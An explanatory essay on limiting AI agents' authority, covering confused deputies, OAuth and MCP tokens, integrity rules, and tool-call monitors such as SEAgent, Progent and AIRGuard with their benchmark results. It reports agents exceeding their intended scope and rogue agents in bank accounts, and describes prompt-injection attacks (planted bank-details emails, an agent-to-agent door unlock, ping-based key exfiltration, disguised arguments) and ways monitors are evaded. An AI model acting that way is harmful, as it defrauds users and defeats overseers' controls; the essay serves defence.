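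Neither company's logs stopped the theft. Capital One learned of it from a stranger's email on 17 July 2019, 117 days after Thompson first copied its data. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), says such attacks often escape detection because the attacker uses only access that a legitimate user already has, which makes individual requests look normal. He calls the underlying problem "authorization sprawl".

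To get the same benefit from its logs, the wholesale company has to give the accounts agent its own identity instead of a clerk's login. An agent's log also has to contain more than a conventional program's, because investigators can read a program's code to learn why it made a request. A record that the agent changed a supplier's account number is much less useful without the email the agent had just read.

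Surveys suggest that many companies overestimate how well they control their agents. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% of 1,100 decision-makers said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could audit every agent action. Asked for their two main controls, only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do, which was the least popular answer. In another survey, funded by Cequence, which sells security for agents, 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with least privilege. TechInformed reports that the survey covered 202 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the agent security company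 Zenity, also reports that agents often exceed their intended permissions.

Sponsors that sell a remedy benefit from alarming results. The answers are also managers' impressions, which nobody checked against the agents' actual permissions. The gap between 94% and 33% is harder to dismiss, because the same group gave both answers.

### Trimming permissions from logs

Once a cloud service has run for a few months, its owner can compare the permissions its role has with the ones it has used, and remove the rest. Amazon offers a tool for this called Access Advisor. The method would probably have worked at Capital One. According to Martini, the firewall's role did not normally list buckets, and between January and July 2019 it opened one of the stolen files only once, when Thompson copied it. Removing unused permissions would have blocked her second command, which listed the buckets, and probably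 much of the third, which copied the files.

The method relies on a service's needs staying much the same. After a few months, a firewall has used nearly every permission it will ever use. An agent that gets a different task each day keeps needing new ones. An estimate devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good shows how much this matters. If each task requires one folder on the shared drive, then:

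```
chance that the next task needs a folder not yet in the log
    ≈  (folders used exactly once) / (tasks in the log)
```

Suppose the accounts agent has completed 500 tasks and 75 folders appear in its log exactly once. The estimate is 75/500, or 15%. If the company limited the agent's access to the folders in the log, about one in seven of its next tasks would fail for lack of permission. For a firewall that has used each of its permissions hundreds of times, the estimate is zero. The formula assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so a change in the agent's work, such as helping with an audit, would make the log an even poorer guide.

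A log also records what an agent did, which may differ from what it needed to do. If the agent once searched the staff files, whether to find a missing purchase order or because of a planted email, a policy built from the log would let it do so again. A conventional service's code limits what it does on its own, so its log contains fewer unneeded actions.

Trimming unused permissions has a further weakness against prompt injection. Thompson needed a permission that the firewall never used, but a fraudster who writes to the accounts agent needs it to edit a supplier record and pay an invoice. The agent does both every week, so its logs would not show that those permissions are unnecessary. Some researchers therefore try to generate a new policy for each task instead of one for each agent.

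A company could still trim its agents' permissions much as it trims a firewall's if most agents in use have narrow, repetitive jobs, but the evidence that they do is weak. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that more than 43% of surveyed organisations run between six and 20 distinct agents and nearly 40% run more than 20, in functions such as help desks and customer support. A company with 20 agents has probably given each a limited job. But the number of agents doesn't show how varied each one's work is, and the functions also include software development, where tasks differ widely.

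The wholesale company could narrow its agent's job, for instance to handling invoices. It could also grant access to larger units. If all 75 rarely used folders belong to the purchasing department, access to that department's whole section of the drive would prevent most of the failures, but it would also expose purchasing files that the agent never needs. The company can test whether the optimistic view holds for its agent by calculating the estimate each month. If the estimate falls close to zero, the company can reasonably use the logs to trim the agent's permissions. If it remains near 15% after a year, the agent's work is open-ended, and the company needs another way to decide what the agent may do.

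## Whose authority should an agent act with?

Even when nobody can list an agent's tasks in advance, a company can limit each action to what the person behind the request is allowed to do. Software often loses track of who that person is, and a program with broad permissions can then become a confused deputy, as Capital One's firewall did. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

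### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The accident happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT. The file was in a system directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.
2. Customers could ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it.
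3. The system directory also contained BILL, the file with Tymshare's billing records. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

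The operating system did check the request, as complete mediation requires, but against the compiler's permissions rather than the customer's. Hardy explains that the compiler needed its own authority for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. The compiler's permission to write in the directory was ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to every request a program makes, no matter who prompted the request.

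The obvious repairs had drawbacks. If the compiler refused all file names in the system directory, it would also block customers who had a right to write there. Banning the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

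He concluded that the system needed capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer who wasn't allowed to write to BILL would have no capability for it to give. The compiler would hold a separate capability for STAT and use it only for the statistics. *Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides, describes file descriptors as a similar mechanism in ordinary operating systems. A file descriptor is a program's handle to one open file.

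### Web pages and cloud accounts

Web developers call their version of this problem cross-site request forgery. When the wholesale company's clerk logs in to the bank's website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to its later requests to the bank. Suppose she then opens an attacker's page in another tab, and a hidden form on that page sends the bank an order to pay the attacker $9,500. If the browser attaches the cookie, the bank receives an order that the clerk never saw, along with her valid login.

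The bank usually prevents this by putting an unpredictable value in its payment form and refusing any order without it. The attacker's page can make the browser send a request, but it can't read the bank's page to find the value. Like a capability, the value ties the right to pay to something the bank gave the clerk for that purpose. Browsers can also leave the cookie out of requests that start on another site.

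Cloud customers face a version that involves three companies. Suppose the wholesale company hires a monitoring service to watch its AWS systems. The company creates a role, lets the service's AWS account use it, and tells the service the role's name. An attacker signs up with the same service and enters the company's role name as his own. The service has permission to use that role, so it fetches the company's data and shows it to the attacker.

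AWS's remedy is an external identifier. The monitoring service assigns a different one to each customer and includes it whenever it asks to use a customer's role. The wholesale company adds a condition to the role:

```
allow the monitoring service to use this role
    only if  external_id = "customer-5521"
```

When the service acts for the attacker, it sends the attacker's identifier, and AWS denies the request. The identifier doesn't have to be secret, but the service has to assign it, because an attacker who could choose his own would pick the victim's, 5521.

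These solutions all require a deputy that can keep its masters' requests apart. The compiler's code distinguished statistics from debugging output, and the monitoring service can identify which customer has logged in. An AI agent receives the clerk's instruction and the stranger's email in the same input, and the model bases its actions on both. Capabilities would still limit what the agent could reach, but if it held one for the purchasing folder and another for paying a supplier, a planted email could lead it to misuse either. This is why David C describes language models as inherently confusable.

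### Three ways to lend an agent authority

An agent with one broad account can become a confused deputy without any attack. Suppose the accounts agent also works for the legal department and can read the contract archive. A junior clerk who is not allowed into the archive asks the agent what one supplier's competitor charges. Access to the archive depends only on the agent's account, so the lookup succeeds and the agent tells the clerk the price.

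A company can choose between three arrangements. The agent can act as the user, with the user's login. It can act under its own account, whoever is asking. Or it can have delegated access, which covers only what both the user and the agent may do. Let A be the clerk's personal mailbox, B the supplier records, C the purchasing folder and D the contract archive:

```
clerk may reach    U = {A, B, C}
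agent may reach    G = {B, C, D}

acting as the clerk             U     = {A, B, C}
acting under its own account    G     = {B, C, D}
delegated access                U ∩ G = {B, C}
```

The choice determines which attacks remain possible:

| Attempt | Acting as the clerk | Own account | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks for a contract she may not see (D) | Blocked | Possible | Blocked |
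| A planted email asks for a contract (D) | Blocked | Possible | Blocked |
| A planted email asks for the clerk's private mail (A) | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| A planted email changes a supplier's bank details (B) | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Delegated access blocks the most, and it lets the log record both the clerk and the agent. But it does nothing about the bank-details email, because both the clerk and the agent are allowed to edit supplier records. Delegation limits the agent to what the clerk could do, which is much more than she asked it to do.

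Even a permission that exactly matches the request may not be enough. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a homeowner who tells an agent to give his daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that gives a different ID for the guest, and the agent gives the attacker access. The owner had authorised the agent to read the message and to grant someone access, so only the ID was wrong.

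Delegation also requires a user to grant the authority. If the accounts agent starts on the supplier inbox at six in the morning, before anyone has logged in, the company has to decide whose rights it should use. A clerk could approve the job in advance, but the agent would then hold part of her authority while she is asleep. It may be better to give the agent its own account, provided that the account's permissions are narrow and nobody else can instruct the agent. The company would then have to deny that account access to the contract archive and set up a separate agent for the lawyers.

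### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Most companies that implement delegation build on OAuth, a set of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). OAuth lets a user give a program limited access without revealing a password. The user logs in at an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues the program an access token. The token carries scopes, which are labels for what it permits, such as "read supplier records".

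In 2020 the IETF published OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which lets a program swap one token for another. An agent can present the clerk's token together with a token that proves its own identity, and receive a new token that names both. The main fields might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "clerk-17",
  "act":   { "sub": "accounts-agent" },
  "aud":   "supplier-records",
  "scope": "read edit-address"
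}
```

In the token, `sub` (the subject) identifies the user the agent acts for, `act` identifies the agent, and `aud` (the audience) identifies the service that should accept the token. The standard distinguishes this delegation from impersonation, in which the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from the user.

A token in this format does not by itself limit the agent to U ∩ G. The authorisation server has to work out which scopes both parties are entitled to, and the supplier-records service has to enforce them. Chains of agents are harder to limit. If the accounts agent passes a job to a second agent, the token can list both, but the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the user and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed for information only, so the decision does not take into account whether an untrustworthy agent started the request.

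Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside services. Each service runs an MCP server, which offers its functions to agents as tools. The MCP specification *Authorization* (November 2025) makes authorisation optional, and its OAuth rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. A server on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from its local settings, so an agent that uses it gets whatever access those credentials give.

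Where MCP uses OAuth, it ties each token to one server. Since June 2025, an agent's program has had to name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token was meant for it, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. Suppose the accounts agent uses a parcel-tracking server run by an outside firm. If the payment service accepted any valid token for the clerk, a dishonest employee of that firm could use the agent's token to make a payment. With the check, the payment service rejects the token because it was issued for the tracking server. WorkOS says both steps are still widely omitted.

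*MCP Server Patterns for Enterprise AI Agents* (Digital Applied, 2026) notes that MCP also forbids a server from passing the token it receives to another service. If the supplier-records server needs something from the payment service, it has to get a separate token. Otherwise the payment service could check and log the server's request as if the agent had made it.

These rules keep a token from working in the wrong place, but they can't detect that an agent is using the right token on a fraudster's behalf. The token identifies the clerk whether the agent is following her instructions or those in an email she has never opened.

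The current version of MCP, from July 2026, makes more allowance for long tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, describes step-up authorisation, in which an agent begins with few scopes and requests more when it needs them. When requesting more, the program should keep the scopes it requested earlier. This avoids repeated approvals, but an agent then tends to have more access late in a task, when it has probably also read more text from strangers. The new version also explains how programs can request refresh tokens, like those in the Drift theft.

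Companies can now manage these approvals centrally. In June 2026 MCP added a system in which a company's login service grants access to every approved server when an employee signs in, according to rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026). Employees no longer have to judge permission screens, and the company can leave an untrusted server off the list. But an agent that needs only one approved server may get access to all of them. The system uses a type of token exchange that began as a draft in the IETF's OAuth working group. Another IETF group, WIMSE, is working on how programs prove their identity to services in other organisations.

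The US standards agency NIST is still collecting views. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes those comments and invites feedback on further material as it appears. Companies that deploy agents in late 2026 therefore have detailed rules for issuing and checking tokens, but little official guidance on how much of an employee's authority an agent should receive.

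### Why JPMorgan turned agents away

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems, because the risk to customers and the bank was too great. A spokesperson described the policy more narrowly to Fortune (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The bank blocks outside agents that it detects trying to enter an account with a customer's login details, but it supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect banks to other companies' services.

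JPMorgan rejects agents that act as the user but accepts a form of delegation. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, including moving money, and the bank can't easily tell the two apart. Because the agent has no separate identity, the bank can't set a lower payment limit for the agent alone or shut it out without also changing the customer's login. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that executives also warned that customers could be liable if an agent with their credentials does something they didn't want. The bank says it is working on a safer way to give agents access.

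Hong presents the policy as a setback for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September. Muse connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a financial technology company, and uses the balances, transactions and other information it receives to give advice. This connection appears closer to the data sharing that JPMorgan supports than to the password sharing it blocks. Meta would not say whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks shut out agents. Meta is also working with Sierra, a customer service company, to develop Poppy, a protocol that lets a personal agent identify itself to a business and obtain the customer's permission.

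Other financial companies also limit what an agent may do once it has access. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to their investment accounts. The assistants can prepare trades, which the customer must approve, but can't make payments or withdraw money. According to EconoTimes, some banks allow or are considering view-only connections. A planted message could still lead an agent with view-only access to reveal a customer's balance, but the agent couldn't transfer the money.

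It is unclear how much harm outside agents have done so far. EconoTimes relays an Axios report that major US banks had found agents in customer accounts, and that some appeared to have exceeded their instructions and some had contacted bank call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley, which it named, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Banks also have a commercial interest in deciding which outside services can reach their customers. The security argument against shared passwords does not depend on past harm, because it would apply even to an agent that had never made a mistake.

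### Lowering an agent to the author's level

Delegation takes account of who started a task. The bank-details email gets past it because someone else's text can redirect the task later. A stricter rule would also take account of everyone whose text the agent has read. David C credits the idea to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the notation used above, with R(x) for what author x may do:

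```
effective rights = U ∩ G ∩ R(author 1) ∩ R(author 2) ∩ …
```

A stranger has no right to edit the company's supplier records, so once the agent has read a stranger's email, it can't edit those records either. The bank-details email therefore fails even if it deceives the model.

The idea has a precedent in the integrity model that Kenneth Biba developed in the 1970s to protect important data from unreliable sources. Narisetty and colleagues apply it to agents. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, and a program may not write to anything above its own level. In the strict form of the model, a program also may not read anything below its level. An agent that has to read email needs the more lenient low-water-mark form, in which a program may read such data but sinks to the level of the data:

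```
after reading text t:     level(agent) = min( level(agent), level(t) )
before taking action a:   allow only if  level(agent) ≥ level(a)
```

Suppose the clerk has level 2, an approved supplier level 1 and a stranger level 0. Changing bank details requires level 2. The agent starts at level 2 with the clerk's instruction and drops to 0 when it opens the stranger's email, so the monitor blocks the change. This check requires identifying who wrote the text, but not interpreting it.

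Biba's model is weaker than the Willison–Bista rule in one respect, because it protects data from improper changes but doesn't keep it secret. An agent at level 0 may still read the contract archive, which the Willison–Bista rule forbids because the stranger isn't allowed to read it. Even that rule comes too late if the agent read the contracts before it opened the email, because the prices would already be in its input and it might include them in a reply.

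This rule severely limits the usefulness of an agent whose job is to read strangers' messages and act on them. The accounts agent's level drops when it reads any invoice, genuine or fraudulent, so it can't pay the genuine ones. Its level also never rises again by itself. Reading one advertisement at nine o'clock would leave it at level 0 for the rest of the day, unless the company restarted it with an empty input for each email.

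Narisetty and colleagues describe endorsement by a trusted channel as the only legitimate way to raise a trust level after it has dropped. For routine invoices, the channel could be a short program that compares the invoice number, supplier and amount with a purchase order and endorses the payment if they match. That would make the agent useful again for much of its work. A person would still have to confirm a new bank account, because it would not appear in any purchase order. Labelling pieces of data separately could restore more of the agent's usefulness, because one email would then not have to affect everything the agent does.

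The rule also depends on correctly identifying who wrote each text. Most designs trust whatever the user enters, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user may paste in someone else's text. If the clerk copies the fraudster's email into the chat, the monitor gives it level 2. If a fraudster takes over an approved supplier's mailbox, emails sent from it get level 1 instead of 0, which is still not enough to change bank details.

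### One agent asks another

A company that runs several agents can have confused deputies among them. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to each other. A user installs a web browser application that includes a search agent from an unknown developer, which can search Google but can't control the locks in the house. The search agent's hidden system prompt instructs it to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. When the user searches, the lock agent unlocks the door. The attack also worked with an honest search agent that had read a planted instruction on a web page.

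The lock agent has the same role as Tymshare's compiler. It has permission to unlock the door, and nothing outside its model checks who wanted the door open. A similar case in a company might be a scheduling agent asking the accounts agent to pay an invoice "for the finance director".

In January 2026 Ji and colleagues proposed SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework. Under mandatory access control, a central policy governs every program, and a program can't grant exceptions. SEAgent draws a graph of each task as it runs, with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. People label the agents and tools beforehand, with help from a language model. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with a list of forbidden patterns. One of its rules amounts to this:

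```
deny   agent X → … → tool Y
if     X is unverified  and  Y is more than slightly sensitive
```

The path from the search agent through the lock agent to the door matches the pattern, so the door stays locked. SEAgent doesn't interpret the message, and it doesn't matter how many agents pass the request along. Unlike a decision based on the exchanged OAuth token, SEAgent's decision takes into account which agent began the request.

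Another rule simplifies Biba's model to two levels. If unfiltered outside content came earlier on the path, the rule denies any call to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that changes something. To keep old content from blocking an agent forever, SEAgent clears the agent's input and the graph after each exchange with the user. If a later request needs earlier information, SEAgent restores the relevant entries with a record of where they came from.

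On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, planted instructions succeeded in 39.14% of attacked scenarios without a defence and in none with SEAgent. There is much less evidence on attacks between agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks, so they show only that SEAgent stops their own example.

The researchers tested SEAgent's usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, with 214 tasks. When each task was put into a single request, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before it recorded health data or booked an appointment. In the original version, which carries information over from earlier exchanges, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3% with SEAgent, and from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks with two tools. The researchers also ran SEAgent on travel and mortgage tasks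 shared among several agents, but without labels or policies, so those results don't show how much legitimate cooperation the rules would block.

The accounts agent would probably fare worse than the agents in these tests. The supplier inbox is unfiltered outside content and a payment is highly sensitive, so the Biba-like rule would block every payment that followed an email. The company could mark the inbox as trusted, as Ji and colleagues suggest for Wikipedia, but the rule would then let the bank-details email through too.

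SEAgent also allows any action that matches none of its patterns. This keeps false alarms low but lets through attacks that nobody anticipated. If SEAgent refused by default, as AWS does, someone would have to write a rule for every legitimate path between agents and tools, and an agent doing open-ended work keeps finding new paths.

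## Does checking every tool call hold when the agent is manipulated?

Checking every tool call works well if the policy forbids what the attacker wants and the monitor covers every way of doing it. In a test published in November 2026, planted instructions led a small model to request the attacker's action in 84% of attacked runs, but the strictest monitor let only 8% of attacks succeed. In each successful attack, the agent put a false statement in a report that it had permission to write.

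SEAgent checks a tool call by tracing the path that led to it. Most other monitors mainly examine the call itself, which is easier to check than the model's reasoning because it consists of a tool's name and a few arguments of known types.

### One policy, two payments

Suppose the wholesale company puts a monitor between the accounts agent and its tools, with this policy:

```
forbid  pay        if  amount > 10000
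allow   pay        if  account in approved_accounts
allow   read_mail  if  folder == "suppliers"
refuse  everything else
```

The agent finds a genuine invoice in the supplier inbox, and then the fraudster's email about new bank details. It requests a payment for each:

| Step | Genuine invoice | Planted email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a call | Pay "9,500.00" to "44-01 7720" | Pay "9,500.00" to "91-38 0046" |
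| The monitor normalises the arguments | Amount 9500, account 44017720 | Amount 9500, account 91380046 |
| The monitor looks up the rules for payments | Under the limit, account on the list | Under the limit, account not on the list |
| The monitor decides | Allow | Refuse |
| The agent receives a result | The payment went through | This account is not approved; carry on with the clerk's task |

The monitor applies prohibitions before permissions, so a broad permission can't override the limit. The refusal includes a reason because the LeanGuard tests suggested that an agent may repeat a blocked call if it isn't told why the call was blocked.

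Normalising means putting each argument into a standard form before checking it, and mistakes in this step let attacks through. If the monitor compared amounts as text, a $30,000 payment written as "030000" would pass a $10,000 limit, because "030000" comes before "10000" in alphabetical order. The monitor should also send the normalised call to the tool, because a tool that interpreted the original text differently might still pay the wrong amount.

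### Progent and an independent test

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor that works this way but has a new policy for each task. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It can propose changes as the agent learns more about the task. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent makes a change automatically only when:

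```
A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)
```

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether a policy change would allow any new tool call, for all possible arguments. If it would, the change needs approval from a person or from a setting the user has chosen. A planted email can still mislead the model that drafts the policy, but it can't add a permission without that approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with agents running on GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of attacked scenarios without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. The agents completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it. In this test, Progent approved every proposed expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded. A cruder defence that removed whole tools a task didn't seem to need stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate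 work.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks, because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel.

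Both benchmarks use fixed attacks, and many language-based defences also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. Shi and colleagues therefore tried three adaptive attacks, including one that told the policy model to permit the attacker's tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran an independent test on part of AgentDojo. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the policies. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the policy model would allow it. These are the average success rates over three runs:

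| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording persuaded the agent less often. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted tools, which is the obvious way to get past a monitor. The office results can't be used to judge Progent, because the agent ignored the planted instructions even without it.

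In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues found no comparable loss with GPT-4o, so the small model may have written poor policies.

### The same policy, in the prompt and in a monitor

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, compared a policy given in words with enforcement of the same policy. Its main principle is that content an agent reads may inform its work but can't authorise an action. Only the user's task, a protected policy or explicit consent can do that. The researchers first put the policy in the prompt of agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, and then used AIRGuard, a monitor that checks each call before it runs:

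| Setting | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced by AIRGuard | 4% | 75% |

The benchmark has only 100 malicious tasks, so the drop from 22% to 17% could be due to chance, but the drop to 4% is too large for that. The loss of usefulness is probably real as well, since completion fell by 11 to 18 percentage points with all four models tested on this benchmark. On a second benchmark, completion fell by no more than four points.

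AIRGuard normalises each call's arguments and also describes the call by the kind of action, the target, the expected effect and the content that prompted it. One rule can then cover a file change whether the agent makes it with an editor, a shell command or an MCP tool. AIRGuard can allow or refuse a call, ask the user, inspect a script before it runs or run the script in isolation. A record of earlier steps helps it detect dangerous sequences, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside server.

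For sensitive calls, AIRGuard estimates how risky the action is. A high estimate can make it treat the action more strictly, but a low one can't make it permit an action that the task doesn't authorise. An action can be within the agent's permissions and still serve an attacker, and the estimate can miss this. Of the 17 attacks that succeeded against two GPT models on the second benchmark, 11 got through because AIRGuard didn't recognise the decisive action as dangerous.

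### Four monitors and 33 attacks

A monitor's rules can be deterministic and still be easy to evade. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built four monitors and counted how many of 33 working attack variants each would admit:

| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the agent may use the tool at all | 27 |
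| Simple argument checks | The arguments, with little protection against disguise | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, with protection against common disguises | 6 |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether the user's task authorises this particular action, and where confidential data is going | 1 |

An attacker can disguise a harmful tool call with methods familiar from web security, such as adding their own address after an approved recipient, writing a file path that leads out of the permitted folder, or attaching a second command to a harmless one. Simple checks often miss these disguises.

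The researchers then tested the monitors with two real models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each model and defence, they ran 156 attacks across 13 tasks. In the table, "requested" is the share of runs in which the model requested the attacker's action, and "succeeded" is the share in which the attacker reached his goal:

| Defence | Smaller model: requested | Smaller model: succeeded | Larger model: requested | Larger model: succeeded |
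|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Spotlighting and a model that detects attacks | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Task-bound permissions, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

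Hardening a check helps only against an attacker who disguises the arguments in a tool call. The models here didn't do this, so simple and hardened checks performed about equally well.

All 14 attacks that got past the task-bound monitor came from a single task, in which planted text led the agent to misreport a pressure reading. The larger model did so in all 12 attacked runs of that task, and the smaller one in two. More attempts would therefore gain the attacker little, because no attack got past the monitor in the other twelve tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues calculate from the measured rates that an attacker making ten attempts against the larger model would succeed in 8% of tasks with this monitor, but in 85% with only the warning in the prompt as a defence.

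The detector result favours language-based control. With the larger model, spotlighting and a detector stopped every attack, while the task-bound monitor let 12 through. However, no attack was designed to deceive the detector. Combining the detector and monitor stopped every attack on both models, but the smaller model then completed only 44% of legitimate tasks, compared with 71% behind the monitor alone. Without any defence it completed 50%, because it mistakenly made unauthorised calls that the monitor would have blocked. The larger model completed nearly all its tasks in each case.

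The task-bound monitor's permissions were also identical to the list the researchers used to judge which actions were authorised, which partly explains its low rates. A real company can't count on such a match, because its policy will have gaps and errors.

The study's results on determined attackers come from a simulation that uses formulas in place of the model. One simulated attacker controls the model completely and tries every variant. Defences that rely on the model then fail every time, which follows from the assumption. The task-bound monitor lets attacks through in 23% of runs, none of them severe. When each of its rules has a one-in-five chance of being missing, the average harm rises from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

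The simulation also assumes that language-based defences weaken with each attempt, but the larger model's results with the detector contradict this. The monitor's figures are more informative because its decisions don't depend on how the model behaves.

The simulation also includes a human reviewer, who initially misses one violation in ten and misses more as requests pile up. Without a monitor, the compromised model always gets a severe action approved by asking repeatedly. If the system refuses everything after the first request for approval in a run, the share of runs with a severe action falls to 17%. With the task-bound monitor in place, requiring approval for severe actions adds no protection, because the monitor has already blocked the ones the attacker wants. Reviewing minor actions after the agent has read outside text cuts successful attacks from 23% to 9%, but requires about one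 approval for every two ordinary tasks. These results are hypotheses to test, since no real reviewer took part.

### When the tool call reveals too little

A monitor can only block actions that pass through it. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program that the agent's tool calls pass through, so a company can add it without changing the agent's code. But calls to tools built into the agent don't go through the proxy, so Progent can't check them in this setup. AIRGuard has a similar limit with effects that happen inside a tool. If the tool that edits supplier records also emails a copy of each record to the supplier, the monitor would check the edit but not the email.

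Some calls reach the monitor but reveal too little about what they will do. For example, Claude Code was permitted to run ping, and an attack used it to smuggle out secret keys. Scripts are even harder to check, because a script's name need not match its contents. In one AIRGuard test, an agent had to prepare a presentation with a supplied script that also inserted a hidden note. MELON and another defence, ARGUS, allowed the script. AIRGuard blocked it because the agent had no authority to run programs, but the agent then couldn't finish the presentation. A coding agent without permission to run programs would be of little use.

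An operating-system sandbox can restrict a command without predicting what it will do. Every program must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the sandbox limits which ones it can open. If the accounts agent runs a script to match invoices with purchase orders, the sandbox can let the script read the purchasing folder and nothing else. Any attempt by the script to read staff files will then fail, regardless of the script's name or how the agent came to run it. Claude Code offers this kind of sandbox as an option.

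A sandbox limits access to files and connections, but not the actions taken through them. If a program may connect to the bank, the operating system can't distinguish checking a balance from sending $9,500. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with a browser on an ordinary computer. The operating system controls which folders the browser can write to, while the browser controls which cookies are sent to each website. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcing a policy only on tool calls can leave gaps, because agents lack these intermediate layers. An agent that runs programs and makes payments therefore needs both a sandbox and a payment check.

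### What does a click mean?

The gap between what a rule covers and what a monitor can check is greatest for agents that operate websites through a browser, because their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a click at position (246, 1023) might open an email on one page and delete it on another, so a rule about positions is useless. Rules about web addresses are not much better. When the researchers barred an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site and clicked on the result.

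Their solution is to check the requests that the browser sends to websites. Whatever an agent clicks, an order or a deletion generally takes effect only when such a request reaches the site's server. Each website would publish a list that gives the meaning of its requests, such as "view cart" or "place order". A browser extension called CELLMATE uses the list to compare each request with the policy for the current task:

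```
allow  ViewCart
allow  PlaceOrder  if  total <= 50
```

The agent could get around even this short policy by placing two $49 orders, but CELLMATE can count orders and allow only one. CELLMATE also needs an up-to-date total. If an agent changes the quantity and immediately places the order, CELLMATE might approve it based on the old price, so it slows down rapid actions until the page has updated.

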